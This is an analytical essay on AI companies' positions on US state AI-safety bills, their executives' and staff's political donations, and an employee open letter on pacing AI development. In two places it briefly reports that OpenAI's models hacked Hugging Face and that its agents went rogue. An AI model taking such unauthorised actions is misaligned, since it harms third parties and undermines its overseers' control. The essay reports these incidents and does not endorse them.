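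OpenAI opposed the bill. On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based, and that Kwon had not criticised a single provision. Kwon's point about national security was reasonable, since states have little expertise in it, but Congress was not close to passing a comparable law.

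Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in favour of the bill. According to Techcom's *Disappointed but not surprised*, they complained that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for AI regulation but was now opposing actual regulation. OpenAI said they had misdescribed its position.

Anthropic wanted changes before it would support the bill. In July it asked Wiener to drop a planned state agency and to bar the state from penalising developers for weak precautions before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so companies should be free to experiment and should pay damages if they got it wrong. This approach is reasonable for moderate accidents, but a company has less reason to fear a lawsuit over a disaster so large that the company could never pay the damages.

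Wiener accepted several of Anthropic's requests. Techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature* reports that the amendments replaced possible criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowed the attorney general's powers. Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

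On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a letter urging Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote in a personal capacity and recommended the bill without Amodei's reservations. OpenAI and Anthropic had stated their positions more than two weeks earlier, so the letter cannot have caused those positions, and neither company is known to have changed its position afterwards. The signatories were also addressing the governor, who could sign the bill regardless of their employers' positions.

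Staff from all five companies had signed the same text, but their employers took different positions on the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, said publicly that California should probably pass it, which took less effort than Anthropic's letters.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) cites his explanation that the bill would impose stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. Politico reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had urged the veto, but so had investors and several Democratic members of Congress.

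### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In 2025, Wiener followed SB 1047 with SB 53, the law whose whistleblower rules protect some AI company staff. He based it on a report that Newsom had commissioned from AI experts. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not include SB 1047's annual audits or its general duty to take reasonable care.

San Francisco Public Press's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that Anthropic gave Wiener technical help with the bill. The company endorsed it on 8 September, days before the final votes. The Assembly passed it 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8. Axios's *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly.

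OpenAI's position is less clear. That August, Lehane (2025) wrote to Newsom proposing a "California Approach", under which the state would treat companies that had joined certain federal or European safety schemes as complying with state rules. He also warned that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot", a passage quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). However, SB 53's heaviest duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

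Quiroz-Gutierrez says that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, while *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it. These accounts can both be true, since a company can privately ask for changes to a bill without publicly opposing it. In September 2026, however, Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". If he meant that OpenAI supported the bill before it passed, the 2025 accounts don't support that claim.

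AI company staff are not known to have written a joint letter about SB 53. The best-known comment from inside OpenAI came after Newsom had signed the bill, and was about the company's tactics. OpenAI had subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had worked on the bill. The company said it was looking for links between Encode and Musk, whom it was fighting in court. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that this "doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

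New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had weakened the bill, largely by pressuring Hochul. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, makes the same accusation about both states' laws. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the New York law after Hochul narrowed it. When the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, later ran for Congress, Leading the Future, the super PAC that Greg Brockman helped fund, spent heavily against him.

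Lehane doesn't dispute that OpenAI shaped these laws. He told Politico that the company had been particularly successful with governors, whom he called "incredibly important". Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder engineers the governor's decisions on AI.

### Illinois in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI testified for an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited AI developers' liability for catastrophes. A developer that had published safety and transparency plans would not have been liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing at least $1 billion in property damage, unless it had caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly". Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, says this exemption would have covered harm from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that AI had helped someone make.

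If a developer carelessly skipped a standard test and its model then helped a terrorist release a pathogen that killed 150 people, the developer would be negligent but probably not reckless, so the victims' families could not recover damages from it under SB 3444. If the pathogen had killed 60 people and injured nobody else, the families could still sue, because the bill's liability shield would apply only to the larger disaster.

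OpenAI's spokesperson Jamie Radice defended the approach in PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, saying it focused on reducing serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. The bill might have encouraged some developers to publish safety plans, but it had no way to enforce them. Law professor Gabriel Weil told Munis that developers would get near-total protection in return for very little. Another law professor, Anat Lior, said that a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter legally when it does something highly dangerous.

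Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It testified for SB 3261 instead, which would have required independent audits of developers' safety and child protection plans, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Both bills needed a full Senate vote by 15 May.

OpenAI changed its position within about a month:

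- **April:** OpenAI testifies for SB 3444. By 17 April Anthropic has publicly opposed it.
- **April and May:** OpenAI employees express disappointment at the company's support for the bill. In May they confront Lehane at a tense meeting.
- **The week before 20 May:** OpenAI endorses a different bill, SB 315. It also drops its support for SB 3444, on a date that Transformer does not give.
- **By 9 June:** The legislature has passed SB 315 with broad support.
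- **6 July:** Governor JB Pritzker signs it.
- **15 July:** Lehane asks other states to copy its main elements.

SB 315 is much closer to what Anthropic wanted in April than to SB 3444. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes it as modelled on the California and New York laws. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, reports that it goes further than either by requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a 2024 bill with annual audits, so its position on SB 315 was a real change, although SB 315 creates little of the new liability that SB 1047 would have.

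Calvin, who had spent two years fighting OpenAI over these bills, was pleasantly surprised by its endorsement, which looked to him like a "deliberate reset". He had expected the company to ask Illinois to copy the California and New York laws "without audits".

But OpenAI did not want other states to go much further. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, a post published after the signing, Lehane (2026) asked them to converge on published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He warned that adding more would risk "policy creep" and a confusing patchwork, and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems. Fifty different reporting systems would be wasteful, but identical laws would also protect OpenAI from any state that wanted to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

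### California's auditing bills

On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen an existing law, SB 53. It wanted the law to make developers monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements.

OpenAI was already taking such precautions, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law would impose similar costs on its rivals. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" around established developers if it were extended to smaller ones, but that the protections might also be necessary. A year earlier, Lehane had cited the same worry about small companies to argue for lighter rules.

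On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills that had already passed the legislature. Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, the same day. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also wrote that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place", which was softer than his July warning about policy creep.

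SB 813 lets California designate independent organisations to assess AI systems, while AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or accept a job in which a financial interest would compromise them. But neither law requires a developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A voluntary audit may help a developer defend itself against a claim for damages. OpenAI therefore endorsed a weaker duty than it had accepted in Illinois, and a little of the legal protection it had wanted from SB 3444.

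The industry was not united behind the bills, although Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* presents them as popular with AI companies. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because it feared California would create its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. Lehane would also have preferred federal audit requirements but was willing to start with a state.

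### The six cases compared

| Bill | What staff said | What the companies said | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | More than 100 current and former employees of five companies asked Newsom to sign | OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic gave qualified support after amendments | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53, California | No joint letter known | Anthropic endorsed it days before the final votes; OpenAI asked for other schemes to count as compliance | Newsom signed it |
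| RAISE Act, New York | No joint letter known | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it after Hochul narrowed it | Hochul signed it |
| SB 3444, Illinois | OpenAI employees were disappointed by the company's support | OpenAI supported it, then withdrew; Anthropic opposed it | Legislators passed SB 315 |
| SB 315, Illinois | No joint letter known | OpenAI endorsed it about two weeks before the session ended | Pritzker signed it |
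| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | No joint letter known | OpenAI endorsed both after they had passed | Newsom signed both the same day |

Staff are known to have taken a clear collective view in only two of the six cases. They failed to change OpenAI's position on SB 1047, but the company did what they wanted on SB 3444. The SB 3444 request was easier to grant because OpenAI only had to stop asking for a favour, while supporting SB 1047 would have meant accepting new duties. Staff may also have argued about the other bills in private.

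### Why early support is stronger evidence

Companies usually pay less to endorse a bill late. Let L be what a law would cost a company, and let d be how much its endorsement raises the chance that the bill becomes law. The expected cost of endorsing is then

d × L

Suppose a law would cost a company $200 million. If the company endorses the bill early and raises its chance of becoming law from 40 to 55 percent, the endorsement has an expected cost of $30 million. If the company waits until the bill is 97 percent likely to become law, its endorsement can add at most three points, for an expected cost of at most $6 million. If amendments cut the cost of the law to $50 million, the early endorsement has an expected cost of only $7.5 million.

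This cost is part of c, the cost of conceding, in the earlier inequality. At the $20 million per departure used there, the expected loss of a single researcher would justify the late endorsement but not the early one. A late endorsement could therefore have come from strong staff pressure, weak staff pressure or simply a wish for good publicity, and we can infer little from it about which was the cause.

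Companies that endorse a bill early may get more say over its text, an advantage the calculation leaves out. Early support can therefore be a way to obtain amendments rather than a sign that the company accepts the bill as written. Politico reports that OpenAI's lobbyists gave substantial input on the California and New York laws.

Support for an amended bill can still be sincere. The employees who wrote to Newsom in 2024 were backing the amended SB 1047, as Amodei was. Anthropic supported the bill without knowing whether it would become law. Amodei wrote before the Assembly had voted, and Newsom later vetoed it.

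OpenAI's record is mixed by this standard. Its endorsement of SB 813 came too late to matter. It endorsed SB 315 before the legislature passed it, but Lehane told Politico on 20 May that he expected the bill to reach Pritzker's desk. The August request to strengthen SB 53 is better evidence of a change of mind, because OpenAI asked California to add new duties to an existing law. Curi reports that policymakers in Washington are frustrated with AI companies for opposing proposals at some points and supporting them at others, so a late endorsement may not earn a company much goodwill.

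### Did staff move OpenAI?

SB 3444 is the best evidence for the employees' claim that they changed OpenAI's approach to regulation. They objected to a particular position and the company abandoned it within weeks, so both the timing and the substance of the change fit their account.

But OpenAI had other reasons to drop the bill. Experts were saying in April that it was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI had little to lose by abandoning it, and Anthropic was using it to make OpenAI look irresponsible. Staff may have sped up the decision, though nobody has published an internal message showing that they did.

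The endorsement of SB 315 is harder to credit to staff. OpenAI was already working with states before the May meeting, and said in April that it wanted Illinois to adopt a framework consistent with those in California and New York. This does not explain why it accepted audits, but there is no public sign that staff asked for them. The tense meeting with Lehane took place some time in May, so it could have come after the endorsement, although employees had been raising their concerns for some weeks.

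The OpenAI spokesperson's explanation that the company's positions follow what it sees in its own technology fits the events of late summer 2026 fairly well. Between Lehane's warning about policy creep in July and his endorsements in September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face and said its next model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) also connects the company's call for binding federal rules with incidents in which its agents went rogue.

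The explanation fits Illinois less well. OpenAI went from seeking protection against lawsuits to accepting annual audits in about a month, and it has not named any discovery in that month that would explain the change. The explanation also doesn't show why OpenAI waited until the day of the signing to endorse SB 813, when it had known about the Hugging Face attack since July. And because AI capabilities are always advancing, a company can cite those advances to justify almost any change of position.

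The remaining explanation is that executives were shaping rules they could not prevent, as sources close to the companies told Curi. Lehane said much the same in his Politico interview. He argued that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, and that the only open question was "what kind" of rules they would adopt. He also hoped that government safety rules would help halt or reverse public opposition to AI. He had little reason to tell a reporter that his own colleagues had forced him to act, but his explanation accounts for both OpenAI's attempts to narrow SB 53 and the RAISE Act and its later praise for them.

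OpenAI can be roughly compared with groups that faced the same political conditions but didn't have its researchers. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act, so legislators' determination to regulate was apparently not enough to change every group's position. But Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, endorsed SB 315 after it had passed, even though it had no researchers to keep happy either. It may have been following OpenAI, or it may have recognized that further opposition was pointless.

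On this evidence, OpenAI's positions on state bills were mostly adaptations to laws that were coming anyway. Staff pressure is most plausible as a reason it dropped SB 3444 so quickly. The safety incidents of July and August are the most likely reason it asked for SB 53 to be strengthened. Internal messages from April and May could change this assessment, especially if they showed that Lehane's team accepted audits because researchers had asked for them.

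California may soon provide a better test. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November an expert group commissioned by Newsom recommended giving the state power to limit how much AI systems can improve their own successors and to order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would start work with the legislature on these recommendations in January. Either power could stop a frontier company's most valuable project, and no company can yet assume that a bill will pass. Endorsing a bill at that stage would put far more at risk for a company than endorsing SB 813 did for OpenAI.

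## Personal donations and official positions: the Leading the Future dispute

AI companies also try to influence who writes the laws. Some donate to election groups in the company's name, while at others executives donate as individuals. An executive's donation is harder to classify than a company's letter about a bill, because it can serve the company's interests without committing the company to anything.

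OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes candidates who want strict AI rules. OpenAI called the gift personal. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that employees criticised the donation as an attempt by company leadership to block regulation. Some of them gave their own money to the other side, and Brockman later dropped plans for a second $25 million.

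### When a donation counts as personal

A donation is legally personal if the donor pays for it without being reimbursed. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates for Congress or reimbursing employees who do. In the 2026 elections, an individual could give a candidate up to $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election. Most companies can give to super PACs, but federal contractors cannot. OpenAI has Pentagon contracts, so it may have been barred from giving to super PACs anyway, which would make its decision to stay out less of a concession than it seems. However, a parent company can sometimes give when only its subsidiary holds the contract.

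Large donors also find it hard to keep their employer's name out of their gifts. Campaigns and super PACs must ask anyone who gives more than $200 for their occupation and employer, and must publish the answers. In June 2026 a tracker run by Transformer listed Brockman as "President and co-founder" and put donations by OpenAI employees at $12.6 million. Nearly all of that was Brockman's own $12.5 million, since his wife had given the other half of the couple's money. The tracker showed no other employee giving to Leading the Future, so the total alone would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's staff strongly favoured it. It showed 19 contributions to Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and was running for Congress, and 18 to Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act.

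Gold (2026) reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that Chris Lehane told OpenAI staff in a February 2026 memo that they were free to support whomever they liked, but that the company would not give to political action committees or advocacy nonprofits. OpenAI published the policy on 1 June. In the post, it separated employees' donations from its own views, promised to be open about any change of approach, and asked people to judge its policy views by "what we say and do publicly".

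The post doesn't address whether employees may use their job titles when they campaign, or whether an executive must tell the board before giving millions to a group that works on AI policy. It applies the same rule to a research engineer and the company's president. It covers only political activity, and OpenAI is much stricter about its own information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for allegedly mishandling such information, a charge they dispute.

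### How Leading the Future works

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* names the group's first backers as Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. The political operatives Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt run the group. Its network includes two more super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, and a nonprofit called Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors.

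Leading the Future was modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Lehane had worked and for which Vlasto is a spokesman. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million in 2024 and won almost every race they entered. Fortune (2025) reports that the group helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of cryptocurrency, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Many of its advertisements did not mention cryptocurrency. Such spending can also influence politicians it doesn't target, because legislators who see a colleague lose a seat after criticising an industry may leave that industry alone.

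Leading the Future denies that it opposes all regulation. It says it wants one national framework for AI, and Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) quotes its objection to rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Brockman wrote in 2025 that supporting AI did not mean opposing regulation. But Congress had not passed a national law. Without one, blocking state rules would leave frontier AI companies with very few rules.

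### Was OpenAI involved?

In its June post, OpenAI said it "does not direct" Leading the Future or have any view into the group's operations. Both statements are in the present tense, and neither covers how the group began.

Lehane was among the people who advised on creating Leading the Future. Transformer reports that people in AI policy circles believe he picked Vlasto as one of its leaders, and that neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. According to a copy of a WIRED article on fast-feed, Lehane told the magazine that he had helped set up the group and had generally consulted with Brockman about his political giving. OpenAI says that people consulted Lehane while the group was forming in 2025 and that he is not currently involved.

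In May 2026 Nathan Leamer, who directs Build American AI, told Transformer by text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When Transformer later asked how the work was divided, he said that the corporate funders "all have a say" but dealt with Vlasto and Moffatt. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Vlasto and Moffatt made every decision. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

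Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. That would clear the company of funding the network, but it would also mean that someone running part of the network did not distinguish Brockman from his employer. OpenAI's denial also doesn't rule out that some of the Brockmans' money reached Leamer's nonprofit indirectly, through Leading the Future, which Leamer said funds it.

The network's policy positions don't show whether OpenAI influences it. On 28 May Build American AI backed Illinois's SB 315 but criticised its audit requirement, which OpenAI had accepted, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. A group that took orders from Lehane would be unlikely to criticise the strictest part of a bill he supported. Yet Leading the Future then endorsed the RAISE Act, having spent millions against Bores and,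 a year earlier, $10 million on a campaign for federal pre-emption. The endorsement moved it closer to OpenAI's position and further from that of Andreessen Horowitz, which had given twice as much as the Brockmans. OpenAI may have influenced the group, or the group's leaders may have concluded on their own that fighting state laws had become unpopular.

On this evidence, OpenAI was probably telling the truth when it said that it neither funded nor ran Leading the Future. But its June post was incomplete, because the company's head of policy had helped design the group and advised its best-known donor.

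The purpose of the gift also matters. Brockman told WIRED that his political spending was about AI policy, not parties, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. Few people would have held OpenAI responsible if he had given $25 million to a campaign about schools. A gift to defeat AI regulation is different because the rules would apply to his own company and affect its value.

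Bruce Freed, whose Center for Political Accountability wants more oversight of corporate political spending, argues that executives' gifts "can pose a serious risk" when they overlap with the company's business, and that boards should weigh the risk to its reputation (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). A board could follow this advice by requiring notice of large gifts and telling policy staff not to advise on them. Banning the gifts would be much harder to defend, because a researcher has the same freedom to fund Leading the Future's opponents as Brockman had to fund the group, and California law protects both from an employer who wants to control their politics.

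### The Bores race

Leading the Future's first big target was Bores, a New York state assembly member who ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. He said AI donors had pledged $10 million to stop him because of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million attacking him when the Democratic arm of Public First Action, which Anthropic funds, came to his defence (Bloomberg Government covered its entry in *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race*).

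By the end of the race, Leading the Future had spent about $8.2 million against Bores, and groups that favour AI safeguards had spent more than $19 million supporting him. Bores's supporters included Dream NYC, a super PAC that spent about $2.5 million, and You Can Push Back, a group launched by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen that had spent nearly $2 million by the day before the vote, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026).

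Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote and then promised to pursue the same AI agenda, Fortune (2026) reports. Leading the Future had therefore defeated its critic but had not gotten a friendlier nominee. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, said Public First Action had also failed, because it wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

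Leading the Future could still hope that other legislators would take the result as a warning. But Bores's allies had outspent the group by more than two to one, so the result is weak evidence that the group's money decided the race. The result was also unusual. A New York Times analysis quoted by Common Dreams found that the candidates backed by the four major AI super PACs "almost always won".

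Brockman insisted that he was acting personally, but this had little effect on how people described the contest. Jack Schlossberg, who finished third, told Bores at a debate that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores replied in a statement to Fortune (2026) that the fight was between ideologies, not companies, and that his supporters included teachers and tech workers. Donation records support his claim, because they show that some of those supporters worked for OpenAI.

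### What OpenAI employees gave

In June 2026, tech workers and unions launched Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, to counter Leading the Future. Constantin (2026) described it in *Guardrails Alliance* as a $5 million effort, but it had reported only about $742,000 in receipts by the end of June. More than a quarter of that came from two OpenAI researchers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000, and Gabriel Wu gave $5,000. By mid-July, Guardrails counted seven current OpenAI employees among its donors, and together they had given more than $215,000.

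Cerón Uribe told WIRED he had become concerned that four years of his research would go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. He gave another $200,000 to Dream NYC and smaller sums to three candidates, for a total of at least $428,000.

OpenAI employees also gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and a third congressional candidate, Manny Rutinel. Together with the gifts to Guardrails and Dream NYC, these donations total about $635,000, two-thirds of it from Cerón Uribe. The Brockmans gave about 40 times that total to Leading the Future alone.

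These donation records are better evidence of how strongly a few people feel than of how many agree with them. Mission Local found only 16 OpenAI employees who had given directly to Bores, whereas 394 later signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. Signing costs nothing, while the average gift to Bores was more than $5,000. US law also bars foreigners without permanent residence from donating, which rules out many AI researchers. Campaigns don't have to itemise gifts of $200 or less.

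Zhao Li, who did the earlier study of company PACs, told Mission Local that these employees "command quite a bit of power in the labor market". OpenAI has no company PAC that its staff could stop funding, so they funded an opposing campaign instead, which costs employees more but attracts more attention. Sneha Revanur, president of the advocacy group Encode, saw the donations as a sign that OpenAI employees felt able to oppose their leaders openly.

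### Anthropic, Google and Meta

In February 2026 Anthropic announced a company donation of $20 million to Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sideline" while others wrote AI policy. By October it had given at least $40 million. The group opposes federal pre-emption, which Dario Amodei has called "too blunt". Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so the public learned of the gift because Anthropic announced it, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. The group has said that employees of OpenAI, Google and DeepMind also donated.

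Anthropic's executives and staff gave to the same side. In May, Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a related committee. Five employees gave it a total of $2.2 million, and another 45 employees gave Bores a total of $254,000. In *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, Transformer counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000, or over $12,500 per donor. Candidates control how this money is spent, unlike a super PAC's money.

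| Company | Gifts by the company | Gifts by individuals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None to super PACs or candidates, as of June 2026 | The Brockmans: $25 million to Leading the Future and $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. Other staff: about $635,000 to the other side |
| Anthropic | At least $40 million to Public First Action | Amodei: $1 million to Public First. Five employees: $2.2 million to the same committee |
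| Google | Funds a California super PAC together with Meta | DeepMind staff: at least $320,000, including $250,000 from one engineer to Public First |
| Meta | $65 million to super PACs, of which $25 million came back, and $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund after the 2024 election | — |

Anthropic, its chief executive and its staff agree, so the company has had no dispute like the one over Brockman. Their agreement does not show that the staff persuaded the company. As with the donations Stuckatz studied, employees may have followed their employer, or people who already held these views may have chosen to work there. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was developing AI irresponsibly.

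Voters can see whose view a corporate donation represents, but a donation is no less self-interested because a company makes it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would favour it over its competitors. Anthropic employees who own its shares would also gain from such rules, but OpenAI employees who want less regulation would likewise gain from it if they own shares in OpenAI.

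Google employees' political donations resemble those of OpenAI employees more than Google's own spending would suggest. Transformer's *$274,451 in individual donations to AI-related political spending organizations* shows that Wiener and Bores received more than half of the $274,451 it recorded from Google employees. According to a note on the page, such gifts may not reflect the company's views. Google and Meta were jointly backing a super PAC in California's legislative races at the time. Employees at both companies can see which group their employer supports, whereas OpenAI's employees had to ask whether Leading the Future represented them.

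### Why Brockman stopped giving

Leading the Future said in February 2026 that the Brockmans' second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter, but it did not arrive in that quarter or the next. In May, OpenAI employees pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting. On Slack, they warned managers that the association was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), an Arabic newspaper summary, attributes this account to messages that Lovely obtained.

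On 1 June, OpenAI published its post. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed it, and his colleague Shantanu Jain noted that staff could now show it to congressional aides. About ten days later, Brockman told employees on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the group kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become such a distraction. He added that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He never announced this publicly, but the New York Times reported it on 30 September.

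The message is good evidence that staff pressure mattered. Brockman wrote it at the time, and the only harm he mentioned was to the company and its people. The warning about Anthropic was also credible, since Anthropic shared the critics' views on regulation. Giving in saved the Brockmans $25 million, so c in the earlier inequality was if anything negative. They also didn't have to change OpenAI's position on any bill.

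The message expresses regret and separately says that he had no plans to give more, but it doesn't say that he stopped because of the staff.

Brockman also had other reasons. The payment was already late when staff confronted Lehane, so Brockman may have had doubts before then. However, Lehane's February memo suggests employees had been asking about political donations for some time. Brockman said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. By then OpenAI was also backing state laws, which made it awkward for its president to fund a group known for fighting them.

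Pressure also came from outside OpenAI. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, credited progressives with making Leading the Future "toxic". Guardrails Alliance said pressure had come from both inside and outside the company. Both have an interest in claiming a victory, but neither credited employees alone.

Meta offers a rough comparison. Two of the groups it had funded returned $25 million to it in July and August 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. Meta is not known to have faced a staff revolt over the money, so AI donors evidently had reasons to retreat that summer even without one. But Meta still left $40 million with its groups and may have found that it didn't need the rest.

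WIRED reported the employees' donations to Guardrails in July, a month after Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to give more, so the donations can't explain the decision. They suggest instead that his concession and the company's post had not satisfied everyone. Wolfe, who had been happy with the post, gave Guardrails $5,000.

Staff pressure was probably a major reason the second gift never came, and it best explains why Brockman told employees in June that the money wasn't coming. But he had already missed a payment in the first quarter, so it is doubtful that staff pressure was the only reason. The full set of Slack messages might show whether he was still planning to pay when the complaints reached him.

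### The money Leading the Future kept

Brockman withdrew "only after the executive had already given an initial $25 million", as Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) points out. Leading the Future did not return that money. It had raised $75.8 million by the end of June, so the further gift Brockman did not make would have increased its funds by about a third. The loss is significant but would not stop the group from operating. Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders had given a combined $50 million.

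Leading the Future's network had spent $23.5 million by the week of the Bores primary, according to WYSU (2026), and by 21 October it was trying to influence at least 48 House and Senate races. Its candidates included Andy Barr, a Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky, who supports federal pre-emption of state AI laws. In October, Guardrails Alliance began a campaign against AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*.

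Employees have difficulty tracing what a donation like Brockman's pays for. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, alleged in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission had sent more than 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026). The allegation concerns who received the money, not who gave it.

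Brockman could still change his mind, since OpenAI's June policy allows it and his message included the qualifier "at this time." In September he signed Trump's voluntary AI safety accord for OpenAI, committing the company to work with independent auditors. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of giving "lip service to regulation" after setting up a super PAC to defeat the candidates who support it. Brockman's spokesperson declined to comment on the donation.

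## The Pacing the Frontier letter and what companies did next

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier open letter of 28 July 2026. Each employer had to decide what to say about it, so the letter lets readers compare how different companies respond to the same proposal. Donations show which politicians AI employees and executives want to help, but they don't allow this comparison.

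### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that leading AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society might need to buy time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow all the leading developers together. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

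A technical tool might let outsiders check how fast a company is improving its models, and a governance tool might specify who can order a slowdown. Neither example comes from the statement, which is only a few paragraphs long.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. News coverage sometimes blurred this. For example, Gold wrote in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that they had urged the government to slow AI development. The signatories also named no bill, did not say what should trigger a slowdown or who should enforce it, and asked nothing of their own employers.

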